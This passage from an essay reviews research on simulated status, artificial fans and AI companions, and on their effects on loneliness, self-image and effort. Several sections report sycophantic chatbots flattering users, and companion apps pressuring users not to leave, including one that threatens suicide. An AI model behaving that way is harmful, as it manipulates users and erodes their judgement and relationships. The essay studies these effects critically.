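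The serious part of the argument is about how minds work. If a computer program could be conscious, then what someone experiences depends on the computation going on inside them. Wanting status is part of that computation, and part of wanting status is wanting to be above others. Removing the comparison would therefore leave a different value and a different experience. Suppose an AI says that it has given everyone the sensations of high status, with nobody below them. The writer sees only three ways to interpret this:

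- **Experience doesn't depend on computation.** The AI could then produce the same feeling from a different process. The writer thinks this leads to vitalism, the belief that living things contain some special ingredient that physical processes can't account for.
- **The AI has changed the people.** They now have different values and different experiences, so they haven't received what they originally wanted.
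- **The AI has put each person in a private simulation.** As in the film *The Matrix*, each of them goes through the same mental steps as someone who really does outrank other people.

The writer finds all three unacceptable. The argument is fairly strong against something like a status pill, which would produce a good feeling without any comparison to other people. Someone who took it might feel wonderful, but it's hard to say why the feeling would be about status. But the argument probably requires too much precision. People's values change a little all the time, and a small change in how someone thinks about rank might preserve most of what she cared about.

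The argument has less force against artificial admirers, which are in the same category as the private simulation. They change the signals that reach the user's mind but not how her mind works. She still wants to be above other people and believes that she is. The writer may be right that this is unacceptable, but since the user's values are unchanged, the reason would have to be that she is mistaken about the world.

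The list also seems to omit the possibility that simulated fame fails to give people what they want, even when it doesn't deceive them or alter their values. Players of Status know that their fans are bots. A teenager can enjoy an hour of fame there, as she might enjoy identifying with the heroine of a novel, and still want the same things afterwards. If she wanted to be famous, she may not have got what she wanted.

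### Effects on people outside the simulation

Simulated status can affect people who never use it, because users' time is limited. In the town described earlier, everyone follows 200 neighbours and has, on average, 200 followers. If everyone gives half of those follows to artificial characters, the average human audience falls to 100. Someone who used to get an hour of other people's time a day now gets half an hour.

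If only a tenth of the town does this, the average falls to 190. Each person who switches takes 100 follows away from her neighbours, but her own human audience stays about the same, so she has no selfish reason to consider their loss, just as Joan had none to consider Maeve's when they competed for a festival slot. Who loses followers also depends on whom the bots replace. If everyone had followed the same 50 stars and 150 ordinary neighbours, and swapped only the stars for bots, the stars would lose nearly their whole audience and everyone else would keep theirs.

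But people content with artificial fans may stop competing for human ones. Suppose half the town turns completely to artificial characters in one way or another, and everyone who still follows people follows 200 of those who still post.

| What half the town does | Average human audience of those still posting |
|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 200 |
| Stops following people but keeps posting to them | 100 |
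| Stops both | 200 |
| Stops posting to people but keeps following them | 400 |

Other people seeking attention gain if simulated status draws away rival performers and lose if it draws away listeners. Artificial entertainers probably draw away listeners. Artificial fans may draw away performers, but someone who spends an evening posting for bots isn't listening to anyone else during that time. Everyone else could end up about where they started, with fewer rivals but a smaller audience.

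The festival example shows more clearly how bots could relieve competition. When Joan and Maeve both paid for videos, each could expect to gain £200 overall. If Maeve is happy with her bots and never applies, Joan gets the £1,000 slot without paying for a video and is £800 better off. Maeve gives up her expected £200, so both of them gain if the app is worth more than that to her. The festival's audience loses nothing, since the two sing equally well. But if Maeve also stops going to the folk club, Joan loses one of her few listeners.

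In romance, a rival for one person is a possible partner for another. Suppose 50 single men and 50 single women in a town are looking for each other, and 20 of the men settle for artificial girlfriends. The other 30 men have less competition, but at least 20 of the women can't find a partner among them. If 20 women also withdraw, the numbers match again, but everyone still looking has 30 people to choose from instead of 50. The harm would be smaller if the people who withdrew would have stayed single anyway, as some of them surely would.

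Simulated admiration may also change what people do to earn the real kind. One reader of Friedman's post worried that private virtual status would weaken a useful motive, such as the one that gets pupils to learn a subject at school. Another thought it might help people who can't get status in the usual ways, and keep them from taking their frustration out on the dog. Both effects seem plausible. A woman who sings at a care home every month because the residents clap might go less often if an app gave her more applause. The residents would then hear fewer concerts, even if she was happier at home.

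## Does admiration from a machine satisfy the desire for status?

Whether people stop competing for human attention depends partly on how artificial admiration affects them. It might make Joan feel better for an evening. It might improve her opinion of herself, for instance by convincing her that she sings well. Or it might satisfy her desire for status, so that she stops minding that nobody listens to her recordings. Each effect can occur without the others, because people often enjoy compliments they don't believe, and someone who believes a compliment may want an audience even more. Psychologists have studied mood and self-image in some detail, but have hardly tested whether praise from machines reduces the desire for praise from people.

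### Respect from people nearby

People whose peers respect them tend to be happier, and income seems to matter less. *The Local Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) compared how local respect and income relate to well-being in four studies. It defined local respect as the respect and admiration someone has in face-to-face groups, such as friends or colleagues, and measured well-being by combining satisfaction with life and positive and negative emotions.

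One study looked at 80 students in 12 American college groups, such as sororities. To measure respect, the researchers combined other members' ratings of how much the group admired each student, the student's own estimate, and the number of leadership posts the student had held. Students one standard deviation higher in respect were about a third of a standard deviation higher in well-being (β = 0.35). Family income was almost unrelated to well-being (β = 0.02), but most of the families were comfortable, and income might matter more among poorer students.

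An online survey of 315 American adults covered a wider range of incomes and found the same pattern. It also suggested why respect matters. Respected people said they had more power in their groups and felt more accepted, and most of the link between respect and well-being disappeared once the researchers accounted for acceptance. Bots may be able to make Joan feel accepted, but they can't give her a say in what her friends or colleagues do.

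Anderson and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 228 people looked at a picture of a ladder with ten rungs. Some compared themselves with people on the bottom rung, who had no respect or admiration in any of their groups, and others with people on the top rung. Those who looked down reported higher well-being than those who looked up, a difference that works out to a little over half a standard deviation. The same exercise with wealth, education and job status had no effect. Nobody's actual standing had changed, so it seems that a sense of being respected can affect well-being without any new respect, at least for a few minutes. This gives some support to the idea that simulated admiration could improve well-being. But every participant looked either up or down, so we can't tell whether looking down raised well-being or looking up lowered it.

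In the last study, 116 business students answered questions a month before graduating and again nine months later. Those who gained respect in the move from classroom to workplace tended to become happier (β = 0.22). Happiness could instead be the cause, since cheerful people may be quicker to assume that others think well of them.

Both this study and the online survey measured respect by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "Others admire me". Joan knows that her fans are bots, so she could enjoy an evening with them without changing her answer.

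### Flattery and exclusion by computers

Researchers tested whether people respond socially to machines long before machines could converse much. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The flattered participants knew that the compliments had nothing to do with how well they had done. Compared with people who got generic feedback, they still felt better, rated their own performance higher and liked the computer more. They responded much like those who got sincere praise.

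These results are rough because each group had only about 14 people. The experiment also didn't include flattery from a human, so the conclusion that computer flattery works like human flattery rests on a comparison with earlier research. The study does show an effect on mood and on people's opinion of their work that day, but it doesn't show a lasting change in self-image.

People can also feel hurt when a machine excludes them. *How low can you go* (Zadro, Williams and Richardson, 2004) used Cyberball, a computer game in which players throw a ball to each other until the others stop throwing it to the participant. The researchers wanted a form of exclusion too trivial to bother anyone, so they convinced some participants that they were playing against a computer. These participants reported losing about as much belonging, control, self-esteem and sense of meaningful existence as those who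 thought the other players were human. In a second study, telling participants that the other players were following a script made little difference.

Exclusion by a computer may hurt people more than inclusion does them good. It would make sense for people to be hurt more easily than they are satisfied, because someone who reacts to every hint of exclusion may keep her friends despite a few false alarms, while someone who trusts every hint of admiration will often be wrong about her status.

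More recent research on exclusion has used robots and virtual agents. *Beyond Attention* (2025) looks for the point at which people start to feel excluded as a robot gives them less attention. For *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings*, Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk had 244 people watch a human either leave an AI agent out of Cyberball or play fairly with it. Younger participants were less inclined to treat the agent as a social being. If that comes from growing up with such software, the reactions that psychologists recorded in 1997 and 2004 may be weaker in the teenagers who play Status.

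### Praise from language models

Language models can praise people for things they have actually said, and people notice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one that neither agreed nor disagreed with them. Those who had the sycophantic chatbot rated it 0.73 standard deviations higher for esteem support, meaning validation and recognition of their strengths, which is a fairly large effect by the usual standards of psychology. In a separate study, 228 people said they valued this kind of support considerably more from someone close to them than from an AI. So a chatbot can give people support that they would mostly have gone to a friend for.

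Knowing that a partner is software seems to change people's opinion of it more than their enjoyment of the interaction. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared human partners with artificial ones that performed equally well. On average, people were about as satisfied with the interaction either way and felt about as much rapport, though the evidence that they enjoyed it equally was weaker. But they considered the artificial partners less competent, less likeable and less responsible for what they did. Many of these studies predate modern chatbots. If the pattern still holds, admiration from an AI companion probably counts for less than admiration from a person, since we usually value a compliment more when we respect the judgement of whoever gives it.

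Whether people think they are talking to a human or a machine also affects how close they feel. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports on 492 people who took part in a text version of a procedure for making friends quickly. In the more emotional conversations, a language model created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants thought it was human. This seems to be because its messages contained more personal details, all presumably invented.

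Other responses persist even when people know they are dealing with an AI. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues found that people were drawn to language models that shared their traits, though they knew the models were artificial. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied whether people believed that advice came from a human or an AI. Petrova (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* that people trusted the supposed human more, but validation swayed them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. So a bot's opinion may influence Joan even if she tells herself it doesn't count.

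People also judge praise by the giver's motive. In *Machine talk*, Chai, Li and Huang (2026) ran five studies of service robots in shops and found that customers took flattery better from robots but preferred sincere praise from humans. Customers saw human flatterers as selfish and humans who gave sincere praise as generous, but thought the robots had no motive. This would help an app that gushes over everything Joan uploads, but would make it a poor substitute for a human listener when she sings unusually well.

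*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that praise works less well when people find it manipulative, but that users generally don't see an AI's praise as strategic. That is convenient for the companies that sell the bots. WishRoll and Inworld adjusted their characters to keep players in the app, though the bots themselves may have had no strategy. Users who knew this might enjoy the praise less.

An audience that can't think badly of anyone has one advantage. In six studies involving 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people feared negative evaluation less after receiving support from an AI than from a human, and that this improved their well-being. Joan might find it much easier to sing a new song to bots than to the folk club. But the club's applause is exciting partly because the club might not have clapped.

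### Favourite celebrities

Psychologists have also studied parasocial relationships, the one-sided bonds that people form with media figures or characters who don't know them. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to describe how radio and television audiences came to feel that they knew performers who addressed them as if in private conversation. Fans mostly understand that the performer has never heard of them, just as Joan understands that her admirers are software.

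Derrick, Gabriel and Tippin (2008), in *Parasocial relationships and self-discrepancies*, found that one-sided bonds with celebrities can help people with low self-esteem. In one study, students with low self-esteem felt closest to celebrities who resembled the person they wanted to be. In another, such students saw themselves as closer to that ideal after being reminded of their favourite celebrity. University at Buffalo's *Study Finds If Your Self Esteem Is Low* (2008) describes this as a benefit that people with low self-esteem do not receive in real relationships. A plausible explanation is that a celebrity can't reject them.

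But the students were admiring a celebrity, and they apparently came to feel a little more like that celebrity without being admired themselves. If this is how the effect works, the closest parallel to the celebrity may be the persona that a user plays. Joan might feel closer to her ideal self by playing the pop star Delphine for an hour, even if the crowd were much less enthusiastic.

AI companions also do things that celebrities can't. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) notes that they reply to the user, seem to understand her, and reliably approve of her at any hour. He expects this to produce especially strong attachment, but a user can be deeply attached to a companion and still feel that she has low status.

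The later evidence on celebrities is not very independent, because Gabriel co-wrote both later papers as well as the original. *Social Comparison, Parasocial Relationships, and Attachment Style* (Paravati, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) says that parasocial bonds can help people see themselves more favourably, much as friendship can. The survey *How Parasocial Relationships Affect Our Self-Concepts* (Gabriel, Young and colleagues, 2023) also covers contrast effects, in which people compare themselves with a media figure and come off worse.

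### Do flattering chatbots inflate people's self-image?

The most direct evidence that they do comes from Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Their three experiments involved 3,285 people, who had short conversations with chatbots, mostly about politics. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the set-up:

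| Participants | Topic | Models | Chatbots compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o | Validating, questioning, uninstructed, and a control that talked about cats and dogs |
| 1,019 | Abortion, immigration or universal healthcare | GPT-5 | The same four |
| 1,183 | Political issues | GPT-5, Claude and Gemini | Validating or disagreeing, each with or without facts, and a control |

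The sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though the conversations were about political topics such as gun control. Apparently, having a chatbot agree with their politics was enough to make people think better of themselves in general. People also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, which would have made the agreement more convincing.

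In the last experiment, validation made the conversations enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme and more certain. An artificial admirer that told Joan she was wonderful might therefore please her without convincing her. It could do more to convince her if it gave reasons, such as her breath control in the second verse.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no such inflation over a longer period. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. At the end, participants rated themselves against the average person. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 0.06 standard deviations higher than users of the neutral one did, a difference that could easily be chance. When they compared themselves with specific people in their lives, the difference was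 0.11, which could also be chance, though less clearly. With about 340 people in each group, the study would probably have detected an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation.

The two results are compatible if the boost is real but fades, since Rathje and colleagues studied the effects of a single brief conversation. The topics may also matter. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, and a chatbot's approval of such choices gives users little reason to think they are clever.

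Neither experiment is quite like Joan's case, because nobody praised the participants every day for the talent they cared about most. That could plausibly have a larger effect. But Joan has gone out in the first round for years, which gives her reason to doubt the bots' opinion. She may also notice that they like everything. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that a chatbot is likely to respond warmly whether someone suggests that films are getting longer or shorter, so a user who tries both would learn that its warmth means little.

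Many users find the praise annoying. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what ChatGPT users have written about it, including one who screams inside after every response and wants the chatbot to "just answer the damn question directly". Only about 0.26 per cent of users worried about inflated self-importance, but this figure is a poor measure of how common the problem is, because people who have become self-important are unlikely to complain about it.

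### Does the desire go away?

Even a lasting improvement in self-image would not give Joan any status. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that human flattery often has an audience, while an AI usually flatters its user in private. When an employee praises his boss in a meeting, everyone else sees that she is worth flattering. A chatbot's praise can change Joan's opinion of herself, but not anyone else's opinion of her.

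She might still stop caring what other people think. None of these experiments measured how much people wanted others' admiration afterwards, but one came fairly close. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with a chatbot and then imagine discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly, by 0.26 standard deviations, that they had talked the matter through enough. So a chatbot's approval can slightly reduce the desire to talk to a person. But the desire for esteem doesn't usually end the way a conversation about a difficult decision can.

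A better mood after talking to a machine is weak evidence that its admiration satisfies the desire for status. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, texting with a chatbot immediately improved students' moods, but after two weeks they were just as lonely as students who had kept a short journal.

People's choices don't show whether a machine's admiration satisfies the desire for status either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, usually because they found it the most understanding or the easiest to talk to. Someone might return to artificial admirers every evening because they satisfy a recurring desire, as dinner satisfies hunger, or because they never fully satisfy it. The Hype Simulator reviewer who wanted to meet and follow the other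 players already had plenty of simulated fans, but evidently still wanted contact with real people.

A better test would randomly assign amateur singers to get a month of artificial fans, a small human audience, or neither. Each singer would then choose between a sum of money and having twenty people listen to a new recording. If the artificial fans had satisfied the desire for an audience, the singers who had them should give up less money for listeners than those who had neither. The researchers would also need to ask how well each singer expected the recording to be received, because a month of praise might make singers want an audience less but feel much surer that it would love them.

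## What happens to people who rely on AI companions over time?

Researchers have followed users of AI companions and general chatbots for between a week and a year. They mostly measured loneliness, well-being, attachment to the software and time spent with other people. These outcomes are different from status, since a famous singer can still be lonely. The evidence therefore bears more directly on Joan's wish for a devoted partner than on her wish for fans. None of these researchers had people play a fame game such as Status.

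### Comfort that doesn't build up

AI companions seem to relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes chatting with an upbeat chatbot, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Participants rated how lonely they felt before and after.

| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
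| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot that participants took for a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about a quarter of a standard deviation, about as much as the stranger did. The change in loneliness after watching YouTube could have been due to chance. The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks. However, the results held when they ignored the question that had confused most of the people they excluded. Talking to a stranger from an online job site is also a weak test of what human company can do.

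The same researchers then ran a week-long version, in which 314 people spent 15 minutes a day talking to a chatbot with a memory and 362 others only answered questions about their loneliness. In his later review, De Freitas says the benefit persisted through the week but did not accumulate from one session to the next. He thinks the conversations helped mainly because users felt heard.

For a few people the benefit may be much larger. The review also describes a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said without being asked that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Nobody can check what would have happened to those 30 without the app, but even a large benefit to so few people would barely change an average loneliness score.

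Texting a person eased loneliness more than texting a chatbot over two weeks. The trial mentioned earlier, in which students who texted a chatbot ended up as lonely as those who kept a journal, also had a third group. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), this group texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, and all 296 participants were in their first semester at university. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Li notes in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* that the researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

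De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both are reasonable objections to comparing software with people. But a fellow student can also introduce you to her friends, which is a real advantage of human company rather than a flaw in the experiment.

Two other trials in De Freitas's review had different results. In one, 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion made no overall difference to their loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming. In the other, which De Freitas co-wrote, college students used a wellness companion for six weeks. They became less lonely than students who got no app, and felt more connected to their university. Since the comparison group was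 given nothing to do instead, some other daily wellness exercise might have worked as well.

### Are heavy users lonelier because of the software?

People who rely on AI companions chose to use them, often for reasons that would affect their well-being anyway. Studies of heavy users can't easily separate the effects of the software from the effects of those reasons. Experiments that randomly assign people to use a companion avoid this problem, but they mostly produce light users, such as volunteers who chat for 15 minutes because a researcher asked them to, and who don't rely on the companion. Much of the disagreement about companions comes from these limitations.

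*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial that has both problems. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so that finding is only a correlation, and loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The assigned conditions had small, mixed effects. For example, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but, if anything, less dependent. As De Freitas points out, the trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

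The longest study of a companion app has similar trouble with cause and effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented or borrowed characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Users who had made the chatbots a bigger part of their daily lives at the second survey spent less time with people in person (β = −0.17), and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links together, someone one standard deviation higher in intensity of use would be only about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being by this route.

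Even that small figure may not reflect an effect of the chatbots. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether using chatbots reduced that contact or whether people with nobody to see turned to chatbots. App use at the start had no clear direct link with well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and app use at the end.

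Dropout could also have affected the results. Most people who dropped out had left the recruitment website, but heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction works only to the extent that their first survey captured whatever made people leave. Among the 331 people who returned and still used chatbots, 217 described them as companions, up from 173 a year earlier, so for some people the relationship had deepened.

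Reddit posts are a different kind of evidence because people wrote them without a researcher asking. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Replika users' posts from the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika forum. The researchers matched these users with similar people who discussed ChatGPT and its rivals, voice assistants or no AI. Replika users' language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased relative to the comparison groups. Their language about grief and other people also increased, which the researchers consider partly a good sign.

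Matching of this kind can't account for events that never appear on Reddit. The researchers paraphrase one post by someone who has been losing friends, lives on a fixed income and wants to know whether Replika could help. If people tend to join the forum when their lives are getting worse, their language would probably have darkened even without Replika. In interviews, 18 users said that companions had given them practice at talking to people but had also sometimes led them to withdraw from people.

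### Taking the chatbot away

Randomly assigning people to a year of artificial romance would be hard to justify, but researchers can ask existing users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for messages sent from other devices.

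People who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.1 standard deviations. They also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. Mood and general well-being didn't change noticeably among those who had stopped.

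About 84 per cent of these participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only 3 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that when they went without ChatGPT, they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues. Apparently a chatbot can reduce human contact even if it offers no affection, because people no longer need to ask each other for help.

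The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in, so people paid to live without AI for two weeks might have made a special effort to see friends. About a quarter of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, who had a larger bonus to wait for. The study included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone deeply attached to a companion. Vera might not accept that amount to spend two weeks without Teddy, her AI partner. If she did, she might see more people, or she might just spend more time alone.

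### Wanting it more while liking it less

Attachment can grow even while a companion becomes less enjoyable. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the relationship.

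In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder when conversations ended, and more so with the warm versions. Those who had talked to a warm version also said they were about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. The warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. People assigned to talk about their feelings ended up with very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to talk about British politics.

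In many good marriages, attachment also grows as novelty fades. Kirk and colleagues argue that chatbots are different because people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on. Their case would be stronger if sadness had risen steadily, but most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. People can feel sad that something is ending, such as a holiday, without wanting it to continue.

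The researchers also sorted participants by how their reactions changed over the month. For 45 per cent, liking and wanting both rose, and for 18 per cent both fell. Another 14 per cent liked the chatbot more without becoming more attached, while 23 per cent became more attached but liked it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. About one more person in every 23 fell into that last group with a warm chatbot than with a cold one. When the warm chatbot's conversations were also about feelings, as they would be with most companions, the difference was about one in 11, compared with people who had a cold chatbot and didn't have such conversations. That is a substantial difference for software that people used for less than an hour a week, but it comes from questionnaire answers and doesn't show that people had lost control of their use.

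People became most attached to the moderately warm version, and the warmest one put some people off. An AI companion that gave unlimited praise might therefore do less harm than a more restrained one, because fewer people would want to keep it.

Real conversations with AI companions contain many signs of dependence but fewer of harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. It found behaviour such as repeatedly seeking reassurance or leaving important judgments to the AI in 63 per cent of conversations, though in only about a tenth of the users' messages. Visible harm to the user or to a relationship appeared in 12 conversations (10.5 per cent). This could be an underestimate, because a transcript may not show that a user has stopped seeing friends, but people who donate their chats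 may also not be typical. The researchers excluded 41 transcripts of pure role-play, the kind most like a game of Status, because a character's words don't necessarily express the user's feelings.

### Companions that won't say goodbye

Some dependence results from how the apps are designed. De Freitas describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional pressure when a user tried to leave. One character told the user, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another sent a message saying that it had grabbed the user's wrist. In an experiment, such tactics made people from the general population stay longer.

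De Freitas thinks this works because people want to give care as well as receive it. A user who logs off gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in distress. This may matter especially for simulated status, because being needed is one way people feel important. Joan's artificial partner could make her feel more important by pleading with her to stay than by praising her voice, and the pleading would also be better for the company's usage figures.

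*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports more extreme cases, drawn from interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. Companions had coaxed them into further conversation, asked to be looked after and pushed unwanted sexual scenes. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The interviews show that companions on the market have done these things without a user asking for them, but they can't show how common this is, because the sample was small and the researchers approached some participants because they had posted about their experiences.

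A relationship with software may also lack any natural reason to end. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who had begun to worry about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to her. He stopped talking to her for a day because he couldn't face the question. Knox and colleagues hypothesize that the lack of a natural ending can cause harm, but they don't measure it.

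The company can end the relationship at any time. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users' posts became sadder, and more posts described the companion as gone. De Freitas also reports a survey in which Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they used. They expected to mourn only the loss of a pet more. Real fans can desert a singer too, but they don't usually all leave at once, as simulated fans can after a software update.

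### Do other people start to seem like hard work?

Companions might also damage relationships by changing what users expect from people. In the three-week trial described earlier, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The lower satisfaction seems related to how the chatbot compared with those people, since users of the sycophantic version felt almost as well understood by it as by the humans in their lives.

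After a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people also expected that explaining the same problem to a friend or relative would take more effort. Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but they are interesting because someone could see her friends as often as ever and enjoy their company a little less, which a study that only counted hours of contact would miss.

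In research on advice, Cheng and colleagues found that when people in a quarrel had one conversation with a chatbot that took their side, they became more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The paper's title calls this dependence, but intending to come back is much weaker evidence of dependence than having trouble staying away. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used a sycophantic chatbot were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at seeing that person's side, than people who used a neutral one. Flattery may make people surer of themselves without making them think worse of the person they are arguing with.

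If a friend from the folk club tells Joan that her new song is too high for her voice, an adoring artificial partner that always agrees with her might say the friend is jealous. Joan would lose a useful criticism, and perhaps some of the friendship.

### Different users, different effects

An average close to zero can hide large effects. If a companion made one user in ten better off by half a standard deviation and another one in ten worse off by the same amount, the average effect on well-being in a trial would be zero. It would therefore help to know who benefits, but researchers have made only modest progress in finding out.

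Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of sycophancy were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, even though lonely people and those with few friends might be expected to be more susceptible. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up ChatGPT reduced loneliness more among people who had been using it for longer, but hours of use per day made no difference. Long-time users may have built the chatbot into more of their routines, or they may differ from newer users in other ways.

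Users' own tendencies seem to matter a great deal in how they relate to a companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 companion users talked once a week to a plain chatbot the researchers had made. By the third week, they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. If people can carry over that much from one chatbot to another, removing a particular character from the market may not change much for those inclined to bond with one.

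*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected, but closeness was only weakly linked to loneliness. Users did not need to believe that the AI had a mind to feel close to it. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show what they were like before the relationship. Still, it fits the possibility that a companion can satisfy someone within the relationship but leave the rest of her life about as lonely as it was.

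Nearly all these results depend on self-reports. Researchers have to ask people how lonely they feel, but they have less need to rely on self-reports for time spent with friends, which people may misremember. Self-reports are a particularly poor way to measure status. To find out whether a companion had changed a user's status, researchers would have to ask her colleagues and friends.

### Does simulated success replace real effort?

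People who can get applause immediately might stop working to earn it. Zhao and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test and found no sign that giving up AI changed how many hours people worked. Two weeks after the experiment, though, those who had abstained for longer felt 0.18 standard deviations more competent, perhaps because they had got used to doing things for themselves. But participants had mostly used chatbots for help with tasks, which is a different temptation from being praised for work they hadn't done well.

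Economists have studied a closer parallel in video games, which let people win, advance and become heroes without leaving the house. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils, Charles and Hurst, 2017) examines why American men aged 21 to 30 had cut their working hours more than older men since the early 2000s. Young men had also moved much of their free time to games and other recreational computing. People with more free time would be expected to play more anyway, so the economists estimated how much gaming normally rises with free time and attributed the excess to better games. They estimated that this improvement would reduce young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3 per cent, or about 35 to 70 minutes in a 40-hour week.

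This evidence is indirect. It comes from a model of how people divide their time, not from an experiment that gave some men better games. If jobs for young men got worse in ways the model doesn't capture, it could overstate the effect of games. Games also offer excitement, real skill and the company of other players, so even a correct estimate wouldn't isolate the appeal of imaginary success. Paid work is also only one kind of effort, so a change in working hours doesn't show whether men put less effort into other things, such as practising the guitar.

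For Joan, the outcome would depend on what the app replaced. The average playing time reported for Status in 2025 was about 11 hours a week. Her singing would suffer if those hours replaced practice, but not if they replaced scrolling through TikTok.

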